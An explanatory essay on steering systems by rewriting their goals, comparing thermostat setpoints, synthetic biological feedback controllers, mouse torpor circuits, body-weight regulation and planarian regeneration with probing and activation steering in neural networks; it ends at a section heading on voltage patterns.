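# Steering a system by rewriting its goal: biological setpoints and trained neural networks

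## What does it mean to steer something by its goal alone?

Steering a system by its goal means changing the target state it works to reach and leaving it to find its own way there, as when someone resets a household thermostat. In a 1943 paper, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow applied the engineers' theory of self-regulating machines to the behaviour of living organisms. The physiology review *Homeostasis* credits that paper and another from the same year with first linking the two. Biologists have since tried to change the temperature an animal works to maintain and the shape a wounded flatworm regrows, and AI researchers have tried to find and edit goals inside trained neural networks.

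What steering a system by its goal alone can achieve seems to depend on how the system holds that goal. A thermostat keeps its target in one place, as a number that anyone can read and change, but a body or a trained network may not keep its goal in any single place.

### The thermostat loop

A heating system with a thermostat has a sensor that measures the room's temperature, a setpoint that the user chooses, and an effector, the heater, that warms the room. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint to get the error. *Permutation Entropy as a Universal Disorder Criterion* uses a setpoint of 22 °C and a sensor reading of 18 °C, so the error is 4 °C, and the heater runs until the error reaches zero. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction always opposes the error.

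The user can change the outcome without knowing how the furnace works because the feedback loop corrects for whatever the furnace does. If someone replaces the gas furnace with a heat pump or leaves a window open, the heating runs for as long as it takes to reach the set temperature. Without the loop, the user would have to know the fuel, the insulation and the weather, and recalculate every hour how long to run the heating.

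One more quantity matters, the gain: how strongly the system responds to a given error. Suppose the heater gives K units of heat for each degree of error, and the house loses one unit for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The room settles where heat in equals heat out:

K × (setpoint − room) = room − outside

A new resting value is not enough to show that the setpoint has changed. With a setpoint of 22 °C, a gain of 4 and 2 °C outside, a heated room settles at 18 °C and stays below its setpoint. Raising the setpoint to 24.5 °C brings the room to 20 °C, but so does leaving the setpoint alone and raising the gain to 9. The two changes can be distinguished when the outside temperature drops to −8 °C, because the room then falls to 19 °C with the higher gain and to 18 °C with the higher setpoint.

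A steady resting value is also not evidence that a setpoint exists. A bucket with a hole in it, standing under a running tap, settles at a certain water level and returns to that level after someone scoops water out. No part of the bucket stores a target level, so changing the level requires altering the machinery, either the tap or the hole. The thermostat, unlike the bucket, has an exposed goal interface, which is a state that holds the system's goal and that someone outside can both read and rewrite.

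### Levin's axis of persuadability

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has built a general account of how different systems can be steered. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he places systems on an "axis of persuadability", ordered by the kind of tool that changes their behaviour most efficiently. The axis is continuous, and he marks four classes as points along it.

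Mechanical clocks are in class A. A clock doesn't respond to rewards or arguments, so changing what it does means rebuilding it, which takes detailed knowledge of its workings. Class B contains simple homeostatic circuits, such as the one in a thermostat. An operator must know how to read and write the setpoint, but doesn't need to know how the system will reach it. Class C contains animals that learn. The trainer supplies rewards and punishments, and the animal revises its own goals in response. People are in class D, because a good argument can change what a person values and plans.

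Levin gives the example of a pigeon that has to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. An experimenter working neuron by neuron would have to decode what the bird sees and then force it to walk to the right button, which Levin does not expect anyone to manage in our lifetimes. Training the pigeon achieves the same result without any of that knowledge.

Levin treats a system's place on the axis as a question for experiment. It isn't useful to credit a thermos with knowing whether to keep its contents hot or cold, since thermodynamics already explains what it does. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) offers a working measure, which compares the information and effort an engineer puts in with the results that come out. The paper also includes editability in its definition of a goal-directed system. Such a system has "plasticity" if it can reach its goal from different starting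 points and its goal can also be changed. A system can have the first property without the second. The leaking bucket, for example, returns to its level from any starting point but has no goal to change.

Not all biologists are comfortable with this way of talking. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) grant that explanations in terms of goals are often shorter than a full account of the mechanism and can suggest good hypotheses, but warn that they can also leave out critical details and lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They decline to settle whether a given organism represents a goal state, because there is no agreement on what such a representation requires. Their minimum test is whether a living thing can sustain itself and reproduce when moved at random within its normal environment. Most organisms and many cells pass,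 but tissues, where Levin looks for anatomical goals, mostly fail. This disagreement matters less for steering than it might seem, because a tissue could fail the test and still contain a state that an experimenter can find and change. Finding out whether it does requires an experiment.

Levin also describes a kind of control that leaves a part's goal unchanged. He writes that a higher level of organisation "deforms the option space" of the parts below it. The option space is the set of states a part could move into and how easy each move is. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes this mechanically, as a landscape formed by interactions and constraints among the parts. The system moves downhill on this landscape one local step at a time. Changing the constraints reshapes the landscape, but the system still follows the same rule of moving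 downhill.

Levin gives the example of a person who wants a healthier metabolism, locks the refrigerator in the evening and puts the keys somewhere they will be too lazy to check at midnight. The midnight appetite is as strong as before, but the food is harder to reach. A later paper, *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023), extends the idea to every layer of a living system, each of which shapes the options of the layers above and below it. Turning a dial and locking a refrigerator are different operations, and success with one is no evidence that the other would work.

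### Two strengths of the claim, and five tests

The weak form of the claim about editable goals is that they make a system easy to steer. Levin argues for this by pointing to how hard steering is without them. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by four simple rules. Certain patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. The rules cover only a cell and its neighbours, not gliders, so someone who wants a glider to move at a different angle cannot tell which rule to change, or how. If a system's goals can instead be modified independently of the machinery that carries them out, the edit is short and its effect predictable. Levin concludes only that changing setpoint information "may be far easier" for evolution than managing local rules. His argument is good, but he leaves it to future work to measure how much easier.

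The strong form says that steering a system by its goal is impossible without an exposed goal interface. Levin's remark about class B is narrower. It concerns what an operator has to know about a system that has a setpoint, and implies nothing about systems that have none. His class C even counts against a broad reading of the strong form, since an animal trainer neither reads nor writes any inner state directly. Similarly, a tenant whose landlord has locked the thermostat dial can make the room colder by putting a warm lamp next to the sensor. Whether the strong form holds depends on whether cases like this count as steering by the goal or steering around it.

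If we call every means of steering that turns out to work an "interface", the strong form of the argument is true by definition, and therefore empty. To avoid this, we use five tests that set out in advance what an interface has to do.

| Test | What it asks | The thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Can an observer decode the goal from the system's inner state, beyond what its inputs already reveal? | Yes. The dial shows 22 °C whatever the room is doing. |
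| Writable | Does changing that state make the system pursue a different goal, using the skills it already has? | Yes. The same furnace now heats to 24 °C. |
| Separable | Does the change leave the system's abilities and its other goals as they were? | Yes. The hot-water setting does not move. |
| Lasting | Does the new goal remain after the intervention ends? | Yes. The dial stays where the hand left it. |
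| Open | Can the state take arbitrary new values? | Partly. Any temperature on the scale will do, but no humidity. |

The lamp by the sensor is a poor example of steering by the goal alone, because it changes the room's temperature without changing the setpoint, and its effect ends when someone removes it.

Separability is the easiest test to pass by mistake, because damage can look like a changed goal. A rat that stops running to the food may have a new goal or an injured leg. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. Goal editing is meant to change dispositions. To show that it has changed one, an experimenter compares the edited machine with an identical unedited copy and checks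 that unrelated abilities have survived.

### A behavioural sign of a goal

Often nobody can look inside a system to find what sets its goal. Psychologists who study animal learning use a method called outcome devaluation to test from the outside whether behaviour depends on a represented goal. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter pairs the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, so that it comes to dislike them. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it now produces nothing. If pellets still came, the rat could learn afresh that pressing leads to something unpleasant, and the test would measure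 that new learning.

A rat that presses the lever less must be combining two things it learned separately: that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now bad. Psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed. Other rats keep pressing at the old rate, even though they would refuse the pellets. Their pressing is a habit, which the situation triggers directly, without any representation of the outcome.

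A gentler version uses a full stomach in place of sickness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank their fill for 45 minutes before each test. On one day they drank the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another day a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one. They were about equally full on both days, so a general loss of appetite does not explain the difference.

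The same animal can make the same movement as a goal-directed action or as a habit, and the amount of practice does not determine which. Bouton reports that about 360 pairings of press and pellet can produce a habit when the rat is free to press throughout a long session. When pellets were available only during a 30-second tone, rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings. In later experiments, the difference depended on how predictable the pellet was. Rats that earned a pellet in every tone formed a habit, but rats that earned one in only half of the tones did not. Bouton's explanation is that an animal stops attending to what it does once the result is certain. A habit can also become goal-directed again, for instance when the surroundings change or an unexpected reward turns up.

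*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains why devaluation tests for goals in particular. On its account, a goal combines with whatever else the agent knows. Someone who wants to run a marathon without injury, and who learns that stretching prevents injury, starts to stretch without having to practise the whole routine again. Habits do not incorporate new facts in this way. In a devaluation test, experimenters give the agent one new fact and check whether its behaviour changes.

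A positive result is encouraging for steering because it shows that the animal's behaviour depends on some representation of the outcome. But the test doesn't show where that representation is or whether an experimenter could write a new outcome into it.

### What a neural network offers instead of a dial

An artificial neural network is a large web of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are lasting numbers that set how strongly each step influences the next. From these weights and a particular input, the network computes temporary values called activations, which change with each new input. Training gradually adjusts the weights to raise or lower a score called the training objective. Researchers call a network that acts, in a game or in a robot, a policy, meaning a rule that turns observations into actions. The training objective for a policy is usually total reward, and the designer decides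 which events earn how much.

The training objective is not the network's setpoint, because it belongs to the training procedure and the finished network runs without it. Training favours any set of weights that scores well. One network might represent a target and compute how to reach it. Another might link cues to responses, like the rat with the habit, and score just as well as long as conditions stay the same. Both could result from the same objective, so examining the objective won't show which one training produced.

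Reward also limits which goals a designer can ask for, which bears on the test of openness. Abel and Ho review a proof from 2021 that some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present situation. For example, an agent moves back and forth between two rooms and turns left or right in each. The designer wants it to turn the same way in both rooms and does not care which way. Every policy's total reward is one contribution from the first room plus one from the second, so the totals for "always left" and "always right" add up to the same sum as the totals for the two mixed policies. The two wanted policies therefore cannot both earn more reward than the two unwanted ones, whatever numbers the designer picks, so this kind of reward cannot express the goal even though the goal is clear.

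Researchers have two basic tools to look for a goal inside the finished network. For the test of readability, they train a small model, called a probe, to predict some fact from the network's activations. For the test of writability, they use activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction, the steering vector, to the activations while the network runs and checking whether its behaviour changes.

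Probes can mislead in two ways. First, a flexible enough probe can memorise its training examples, so careful studies train a second probe on scrambled labels and count only the first probe's advantage over it. Without this precaution, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) would have wrongly declared a fact about object colour decodable in all six language models it examined. Second, even when a probe reads information correctly, that information may have no influence on what the network does. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes this point about concepts in language models, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) concludes that a probe and a steering experiment together are a stricter test than either alone.

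A robot experiment shows how far reading and writing can diverge. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They trained a probe to estimate how much of a task remained, and it reached an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). When they swapped "apple" for "pear" in the instruction but kept the images the same, the probe's estimate hardly changed. The probe had evidently learned how the scene looked, regardless of the robot's task. Retraining it on swapped instructions, at a deeper layer, fixed this, but R² fell to 0.33.

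Next the team tried to change the activations that their probe reads. The probe computes w·z + b, where z is the list of activations and w and b are fitted numbers. Adding d·w/‖w‖² to z raises the reading by d, because the dot product of w with that vector is d. They used this to raise the reading by 0.2 at the first of 18 layers. Probes at all the later layers read the same as before, and the robot's actions did not shift toward those of a later stage of the task. Progress is not itself a goal, and a failed push along one direction at one layer does not prove that no push would work. The result does show that being able to read progress clearly from the activations does not guarantee being able to steer the robot by changing that reading.

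The reverse also happens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* documents combinations of model and task in which a steering vector changes the output even though a standard method of reading the activations finds nothing there, so neither test can replace the other.

Whether a change lasts depends on where it was made. A steering vector works only while someone keeps adding it. Schulz and Scheuber make a similar distinction for language models, whose behavior depends on both their weights and their context, the text they are given. A state in the weights persists when a new conversation begins, but a state induced by text does not. By that standard, an instruction typed into a chatbot is closer to the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor than to its dial.

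Schulz and Scheuber also propose a devaluation test for machines. It starts with two identical copies of an agent, one trained briefly and the other at length to earn rewards for responding to cues. The experimenter then makes the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and tests both copies without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber do not expect behaviour alone to settle much, because a simple task has many possible solutions. They expect to learn more by silencing the pathway that leads directly from cue to response and checking whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome's value again. To do this, the experimenter must be able to distinguish the agent's goal-directed and habitual components, and ordinary training does not ensure that they stay separate.

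## Is a body's setpoint stored anywhere that can be rewritten?

Many quantities that a body regulates have no stored setpoint like the number on a thermostat's dial. A cell can hold a protein at a steady level, and restore that level after a disturbance, even though nothing inside the cell represents it. Control engineers have worked out how a cell could do this, and two short equations explain the design.

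### A setpoint that is a ratio of two rates

*Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks* (Briat, Gupta and Khammash, 2014) proposes a controller with two kinds of molecule, Z1 and Z2, that destroy each other in pairs. The cell makes Z1 at a constant rate, m. It makes k molecules of Z2 per minute for each of the y molecules of the protein under control. Z1 drives production of the protein, directly or through other reactions. If there is too much protein, the cell makes more Z2, which removes Z1 and slows production of the protein.

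Write z1 and z2 for the amounts of the two molecules, and n for how readily they destroy each other. Then:

dz1/dt = m − n z1 z2

dz2/dt = k y − n z1 z2

The destruction term is the same in both equations, because every encounter removes one molecule of each kind. Subtracting the second equation from the first makes it disappear:

d(z1 − z2)/dt = m − k y

Once the amounts stop changing, the left side is zero, so y = m/k. If m is 10 molecules a minute and k is 0.1, the protein settles at 100 molecules. Doubling m moves it to 200, and doubling k instead moves it to 50. The setpoint doesn't depend on how the cell makes or breaks down the protein, though those details affect how quickly the protein reaches it and whether it settles at all. Inside a real cell the numbers of molecules fluctuate randomly, but Briat and colleagues proved that for a large class of networks the average still settles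 at m/k.

The heated room in the earlier example stayed below its setpoint because the heater responded only to the present error. Here z1 − z2 adds up all the past error, so the push on production keeps growing until the error is gone. Engineers call this integral feedback.

Only a change to m or k moves the setpoint in such a cell. Someone looking for the setpoint would probably measure Z1 first, but the amount of Z1 reflects how much production is needed to hold the protein at 100. A cell that breaks the protein down quickly needs more Z1 than one that breaks it down slowly, even though both hold the protein at the same level. Injecting extra Z1 doesn't change the setpoint either. The protein rises for a while, but the extra protein produces extra Z2, which removes the surplus Z1, and the protein returns to 100.

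The leaking bucket's level also depends on two rates, but a disturbance changes those rates directly and so moves the level. In the antithetic controller, m and k belong to the controller alone, so the cell can change everything else about how it handles the protein without moving the target. A setpoint can therefore be independent of the machinery it governs even if no variable stores it.

### Bacteria with an adjustable setpoint

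Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built this controller inside the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. For Z1 and Z2 they used SigW and RsiW, two proteins from another bacterium that bind to and inactivate each other. SigW switches on the genes for the protein AraC and for a fluorescent protein that lets the experimenters track how much AraC there is. AraC switches on the gene for RsiW, completing the feedback loop.

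The team set the target from outside the cell with two chemicals. The first, a signalling molecule called HSL, makes the cell produce more SigW, which raises m. The second, the sugar arabinose, makes AraC more active, so each AraC molecule leads to more RsiW, which raises k. According to the equations, HSL should raise the resting level and arabinose should lower it. As predicted, fluorescence rose as HSL increased from 0 to 10 nanomolar and fell as arabinose increased from 0.05% to 0.2%.

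To check that the bacteria were defending these levels, the team made them produce an enzyme that breaks down both AraC and the fluorescent protein. In several combinations of the two chemicals, bacteria with the full loop showed almost no change in fluorescence, while bacteria without the link from AraC to RsiW lost more than 40% of theirs in most conditions. In a second version, the controller governed a gene the bacteria needed to grow, so HSL set their growth rate. At one setting, bacteria with the loop kept that rate when the team cooled them from 37 °C to 30 °C, while bacteria without it grew more slowly.

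The controller held its setpoint over only about a threefold range of output. With a lot of HSL and little arabinose, the enzyme lowered the protein's level, though always by less than it did without the loop. A gene's expression rate has a maximum, so a controller already close to that limit has little room to respond. Growth causes a further error, because a growing cell dilutes its contents. If dilution removes a fraction d of both controller molecules each minute, the protein settles at m/k − (d/k)(z1 − z2), which falls further below m/k the harder the controller has to work. Aoki and colleagues chose their two proteins partly because they are stable, and simulations suggested that the remaining error could be small.

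This is a good example of steering by the goal alone, because whoever adds the HSL needs to know only which way it moves the target, not how the cell gets there. But the cell has those two inlets only because its builders put them in. *Restoring circadian gene profiles in clock networks using synthetic feedback control* points to a natural pair of bacterial proteins that work in a similar way, but there was no selection pressure to provide a chemical that lets an experimenter change m without changing anything else.

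The same control law can also run on a computer, where the setpoint is a number that experimenters can read and change. In *Rapid prototyping and design of cybergenetic single-cell controllers*, a computer simulated Z1 and Z2, shone light on living cells in proportion to the simulated Z1, and received a count of the cells' newly made RNA in return. The experimenters chose three different reference values, and the cells tracked them. Whether a system's goal can be read and changed directly can thus depend on what its controller is made of, even when the mathematics is identical.

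### How to measure a mouse's setpoint

The setpoint for body temperature, the textbook example of a biological setpoint, may not be stored anywhere. *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* describes an electronic circuit, modelled on temperature-sensitive neurons, that stabilises a setpoint "a priori unknown but system-inherent". Physiologists estimate an animal's setpoint from the outside to find out whether it has moved.

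Sunagawa and Takahashi (2016), in *Hypometabolism during Daily Torpor in Mice*, used a model with the same form as the one for the heated room. A resting mouse has body temperature TB and lives in a room at temperature TA. It produces heat at the rate H(TR − TB), where TR is the setpoint and H is the gain. It loses heat at the rate G(TB − TA), where G measures how easily heat escapes through the skin. When the two rates are equal:

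TB = (H TR + G TA) / (H + G)

The experimenter measures body temperature and oxygen use, a proxy for heat production, at several room temperatures. Plotting oxygen use against TB − TA gives a line with slope G. Plotting it against TB gives a line that falls with steepness H and reaches zero at TR, the setpoint. TR is therefore the body temperature at which the mouse would stop making heat. A living mouse always makes some heat, so TR has to be extrapolated from the measurements.

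Sunagawa and Takahashi applied the method to mice that had gone without food for up to a day. In a cool room, these mice save energy by entering daily torpor, a period of minutes to hours when their metabolism and body temperature are low. The gain fell by 91.5%, but the setpoint fell by only 3.79 °C. G also fell by 37%, which alone would have kept the mice warmer. So a fasting mouse gets cold mainly because it responds weakly to a low body temperature. Earlier studies of hibernating species found large reductions in both the gain and the setpoint.

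### Switching on the Q neurons

Four years later, Takahashi, Sunagawa and colleagues found a group of cells that lower the setpoint much further (*A discrete neuronal circuit induces a hibernation-like state in rodents*, 2020). The cells are in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate temperature and hunger. The gene *Qrfp* is active in them, and the team named them Q neurons, for "quiescence-inducing". The researchers used a virus to give these cells an artificial receptor for a drug, so that injecting the drug excited them.

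In a room at 20 °C, one injection kept the mice's body temperature below 30 °C for more than two days, although the drug normally acts for only a few hours. Their oxygen use took about a week to recover fully. When a toxin stopped Q neurons from passing on signals, the injection no longer had this effect. In other mice, whose Q neurons responded to light, a single one-second flash produced about half an hour of cooling.

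The team tested whether the cold mice were still regulating their temperature or had lost the ability to heat themselves. Soon after the cells became active, the mice's tails warmed. This happens when blood vessels in the tail widen to shed heat, normally because a mouse is too hot, but these mice were already cooling. At 28 °C they lay stretched out, as mice do in hot surroundings. When the team cooled the room to 12 °C, the mice curled up, shivered and used more oxygen. Anaesthetised mice did none of this in the cold, so ordinary loss of function is a poor explanation for the low body temperature.

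The model's 89% interval for the setpoint was 36.0–36.6 °C in normal mice and 26.8–29.1 °C in mice with active Q neurons, with a median fall of 8.41 °C. G hardly changed, but the gain fell by 95.3%, its interval dropping from 3.43–8.72 to 0.181–0.369 millilitres of oxygen per gram per hour for each degree of error.

The setpoint estimate is less certain than the observed behaviour. The model assumes that body temperature rises and oxygen use falls steadily as the room gets warmer. For the cold mice, the team used only the measurements at 16, 20 and 24 °C, which they acknowledge is a narrow range. A line fitted to three room temperatures can have the wrong intercept, especially if it is nearly flat. The posture and warm tails matter because they point to a lower setpoint without relying on that line.

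### The gain fell with the setpoint

Some round numbers show how much each change contributes. Let G be 0.2 throughout. In a normal mouse, let H be 5.3 and TR 36.3 °C. Exciting the Q neurons takes H to 0.25 and TR to 27.9 °C. The model then gives these body temperatures, in °C:

| What changes | Room at 16 °C | Room at 20 °C | Room at 24 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.6 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Setpoint only | 27.5 | 27.6 | 27.8 |
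| Gain only | 27.3 | 29.1 | 30.8 |
| Both | 22.6 | 24.4 | 26.2 |

In a 16 °C room, a mouse with only a new setpoint and a mouse with only a lower gain have almost the same body temperature. As with the heated room, their temperatures differ once the room temperature changes. The mouse with the new setpoint stays near 27.6 °C, while the body temperature of the mouse with the lower gain shifts by 0.44 °C for each degree of change in the room. A mouse with both changes shifts just as much and settles several degrees below its setpoint.

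Exciting the Q neurons therefore gave the mice a new temperature goal but weakened their pursuit of it. It would not make a mouse hold 28 °C as firmly as it normally holds 36 °C. The intervention fails the test of separability in other ways too, because the mice moved less, ate less and had much slower heart rates, though some of that may follow from being cold. After recovery, however, they performed like control mice on tests of exploration, memory, anxiety and balance, and the team found no tissue damage.

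Part of the measured fall in gain could come from cold tissue using less oxygen, regardless of signals from the brain. Ambler, Pickering and Swoap (2026), in *Hot take on a cool topic*, put this effect at about 8% of metabolism per degree. It flattens the line from which experimenters estimate the gain, because cooling lowers a mouse's metabolism just when its controller should be raising it. But the correction is small. In the worked example, the cold mouse in the 20 °C room uses about 0.9 units of oxygen, and 8% of that is 0.07. Adding this back raises the gain from 0.25 to 0.32, still far below 5.3.

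### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Other work supports the basic finding. *Turn it off and on again*, a review of torpor research, describes three studies from around the same time that all traced torpor to the preoptic area of the hypothalamus. In *Identification of hypothermia-inducing neurons in the preoptic area*, researchers tagged neurons that were active during natural torpor and later reactivated them with a drug, which made the mice cold again for a long time. The tagged cells lay in a slightly different place from the Q neurons, so *Qrfp* probably doesn't mark all the neurons involved.

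Machado, Raffin and colleagues (2023), in *Prolonged activation of EP3 receptor-expressing preoptic neurons underlies torpor responses*, proposed a better marker, the receptor EP3, which connects torpor to fever. During an infection, the body releases prostaglandin E2, which acts on EP3 in the preoptic area. Painkillers such as ibuprofen reduce fever by blocking the production of prostaglandins. Exciting the neurons that carry EP3 cooled mice from about 36 °C to between 24 and 27 °C. Inhibiting an overlapping group of neurons on and off for 15 minutes raised body temperature by 0.5–0.6 °C for more than two hours. These neurons can thus move body temperature in either direction, and the body already makes a chemical that acts on them.

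Machado and colleagues also killed the cells, which gives the most informative evidence about where the setpoint is. The mice still controlled their temperature, which they should not have been able to do if these neurons stored the normal setpoint. They ran slightly warmer than normal mice by day, at 36.9 °C compared with 36.4 °C, and stayed warmer even in a room at 4 °C. They no longer went into torpor when they fasted. In the three mice where the injection had hit its target best, a bacterial toxin that normally causes a fever of 1.4 °C raised the temperature by only 0.3 °C. The neurons therefore appear to shift a setpoint, or something that behaves like one, which other cells maintain. Fever has other routes as well, since a different immune trigger still produced part of its usual effect.

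The group also explained why the cold state lasts. They checked for leftover drug, because a cold body breaks drugs down slowly, but could find none in the blood 12 to 24 hours after the injection. They warmed some mice to 37 °C for 12 hours and put them back in a room at 22 °C, and the mice cooled down again. In slices of brain tissue, a five-minute dose left about 40% of the neurons steadily active for over an hour, judging by their calcium levels. The abstract of the final version (*Nature*, 2025), which is on the *Torpor* page of the Boston hospital BIDMC, adds a second signalling molecule, cAMP, to the likely mechanism. The change outlasts the drug but eventually wears off, so it is not a permanent change to the setpoint.

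Returning to normal seems to need its own circuit. *A preoptic circuit triggers rewarming from torpor*, a 2026 preprint, identifies a separate group of preoptic neurons as important for warming up after a fast. Exciting Q neurons does not disturb everything the body regulates. Hirano, Takahashi and colleagues found that the daily clock of mice kept roughly its usual period while their brains were at about 25 °C (*Circadian rhythms remain temperature compensated during a Q neuron–induced hibernation-like state*, 2026).

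Ambler and colleagues think that daily torpor is not a general shutdown of metabolism. In their view, the brain turns down heat production, the work of the heart and the minimum temperature it defends, and the cold then slows everything else. One of their best pieces of evidence is that when torpor is triggered artificially in a mouse at 32 °C, where it hardly needs to heat itself, its temperature and oxygen use barely change. Similarly, turning down a thermostat on a hot day has little effect because the heater is already idle. The neurons may therefore lower something closer to a minimum temperature than to a target that the body approaches from both sides, although the warm tails and stretched-out posture suggest that the mice do shed some heat deliberately.

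*Central circuit controlling thermoregulatory inversion and torpor-like state* (Tupone, Hernan and colleagues, 2023) poses a more serious challenge. Cooling the skin normally makes the nerves to brown fat, a heat-producing tissue, fire more. In anaesthetised rats whose preoptic area had been silenced, cooling the skin made these nerves fire less, and warming it made them fire more. Cutting the pathway from the preoptic area reversed the shivering response in the same way. The signals reached the heating system by a route that bypasses the preoptic area. Tupone and colleagues believe that natural torpor and hibernation work like this. If so, it would be misleading to describe these states as having a lower setpoint, because a controller that makes less heat in the cold is not defending any temperature.

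The way the mice behaved during torpor doesn't fit inversion well. The mice with active Q neurons shivered in the cold. In Sunagawa and Takahashi's fasting experiments, torpid mice still used more oxygen in colder rooms, though the response was about half its normal size. Inversion might still describe how some animals enter torpor.

### One thermostat or many

All of this assumes that a mammal has a setpoint. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* quotes the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky, who argues that body temperature depends on "independent thermoeffector loops, each having its own afferent and efferent branches". Thermoeffectors are the body's means of gaining or losing heat, such as shivering, sweating or widening the blood vessels in the skin. In Romanovsky's account, no part of the brain works out an overall body temperature and compares it with a target. The loops stay coordinated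 because they all respond to and change the same body temperature.

Suppose an animal starts to shiver below 36 °C and to sweat above 38 °C. Its temperature will stay between the two, and an observer might well report a setpoint of 37 °C, even though nothing in the animal corresponds to that number. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* recommends thinking about human temperature regulation in this way. Each effector's threshold can count as its own setpoint, and the overall "balance point" emerges from the effectors' combined action.

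Sunagawa and Takahashi were aware of the objection and kept the word "set-point" for the temperature towards which all the mechanisms together drive the body. This is reasonable for measurement, because TR in their model summarises what the animal does and requires no assumption about where the target is. It is less helpful for steering, because an experimenter can't rewrite a summary of several thresholds and has to find something that moves the thresholds themselves.

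Q neurons seem to act on several temperature-control loops together. When they become active, heat production falls, the tail vessels widen and the mouse changes its posture. A single stored setpoint would explain this, but so would a shared signal that reaches each loop separately. Takahashi and colleagues found a hint of separate loops when they used light to excite only the Q-neuron fibres that run to the raphe pallidus, a part of the brainstem. The tail warmed, but the skin over the heat-producing brown fat cooled very little. This is weak evidence, since even a single setpoint would need separate pathways to control heat production and heat loss, and the light may have activated only one of them.

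The dispute makes little difference if the aim is only to cool a mouse, because a shared signal lowers its temperature either way. It matters more for precise control. If there are many thresholds, a signal may not shift them all by the same amount, and the animal could end up shivering at a temperature at which it is also shedding heat.

### Does body weight have a setpoint?

The same dispute over body weight is older and less resolved. John Speakman and colleagues set out the competing models in 2011. According to the setpoint theory, fat tissue signals to the brain how much fat there is, and the brain compares this with a target and adjusts appetite and energy use. Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues favour the rival "settling point" theory in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* (2014). They argue that weight ends up wherever genes and surroundings together take it, with little active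 regulation towards any predefined value.

A settling point works like the leaking bucket. Suppose a person eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and burns 30 for each kilogram of body weight. Their weight settles at 80 kg, where the two balance. If they start eating 2,700 a day, it settles at 90 kg. If an illness then changes their weight, it will return to 90 kg afterward, even though no part of the body has 90 kg as its goal.

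Stable weight, a popular argument for a setpoint, is weak evidence for one, because a heavier body burns more energy and so limits its own growth even without a setpoint. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* notes that people eat tons of food in midlife and typically gain only about 10 kg, an error of roughly 0.2%, and takes this accuracy as a sign of regulation. The paper has much better evidence from overfeeding experiments. When experimenters pumped extra calories into animals' stomachs, the animals ate less, and they kept eating less after the pumping stopped until they had returned to their original weight. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. In the simple settling model, an animal returns to its usual meals as soon as the overfeeding ends, so fasting until the surplus is gone looks like the correction of an error.

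Keijer and colleagues raise the strong objection that a firmly defended weight is hard to reconcile with the worldwide rise in obesity. One reply is that the setpoint moves, and *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* reports evidence that long-term overeating can shift it upward. That may be true, but a setpoint that follows weight is consistent with any weight history, so the theory needs a way to measure the setpoint separately from weight, as the temperature model does for mice.

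Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, describe a compromise called the "dual intervention point" model. The body defends an upper and a lower limit, and between them weight drifts to a settling point. This resembles the animal that shivers at one temperature and sweats at another. The model can accommodate both the fasting monkeys and the influence of cheap food, because food and habits move weight freely between the limits and the body resists only at the limits. They caution that studies of large human populations give no consistent evidence of biological control, and that surroundings and culture may override any control that exists.

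If the brain compares body fat with a stored target, no one has yet found where that target is stored, or found even as rough a control over weight as the Q neurons give over temperature. The best-known signal is leptin, a hormone that fat cells release and that signals to the brain roughly how much fat the body has. Its discovery lent a lot of support to the setpoint theory. But according to *Physiological and Epigenetic Features of Yoyo Dieting and Weight Control*, experiments that infused leptin into mice suggest that high leptin levels do not define the setpoint of an obese animal.

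## Can a flatworm's body plan be rewritten?

Planarians are freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from almost any fragment. If someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the remaining trunk grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back within about two weeks, then stops growing. Biologists call the shape at which growth stops the target morphology. Starving worms maintain it by shrinking in proportion. Levin points out that this shape is more stable than the worms' genes. Some species reproduce by splitting in two and regrowing, so mutations build up in their stem cells, yet they regrow the correct anatomy nearly every time.

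Knowing a planarian's genes has not made its shape easy to predict. According to the review *Collective intelligence*, no existing model can predict what head a planarian would grow if half its stem cells came from a species with a different head. Levin proposes that a pattern of voltages across the body stores the target shape, and that an experimenter can rewrite the target by changing that pattern.

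### Voltage patterns and how to see them

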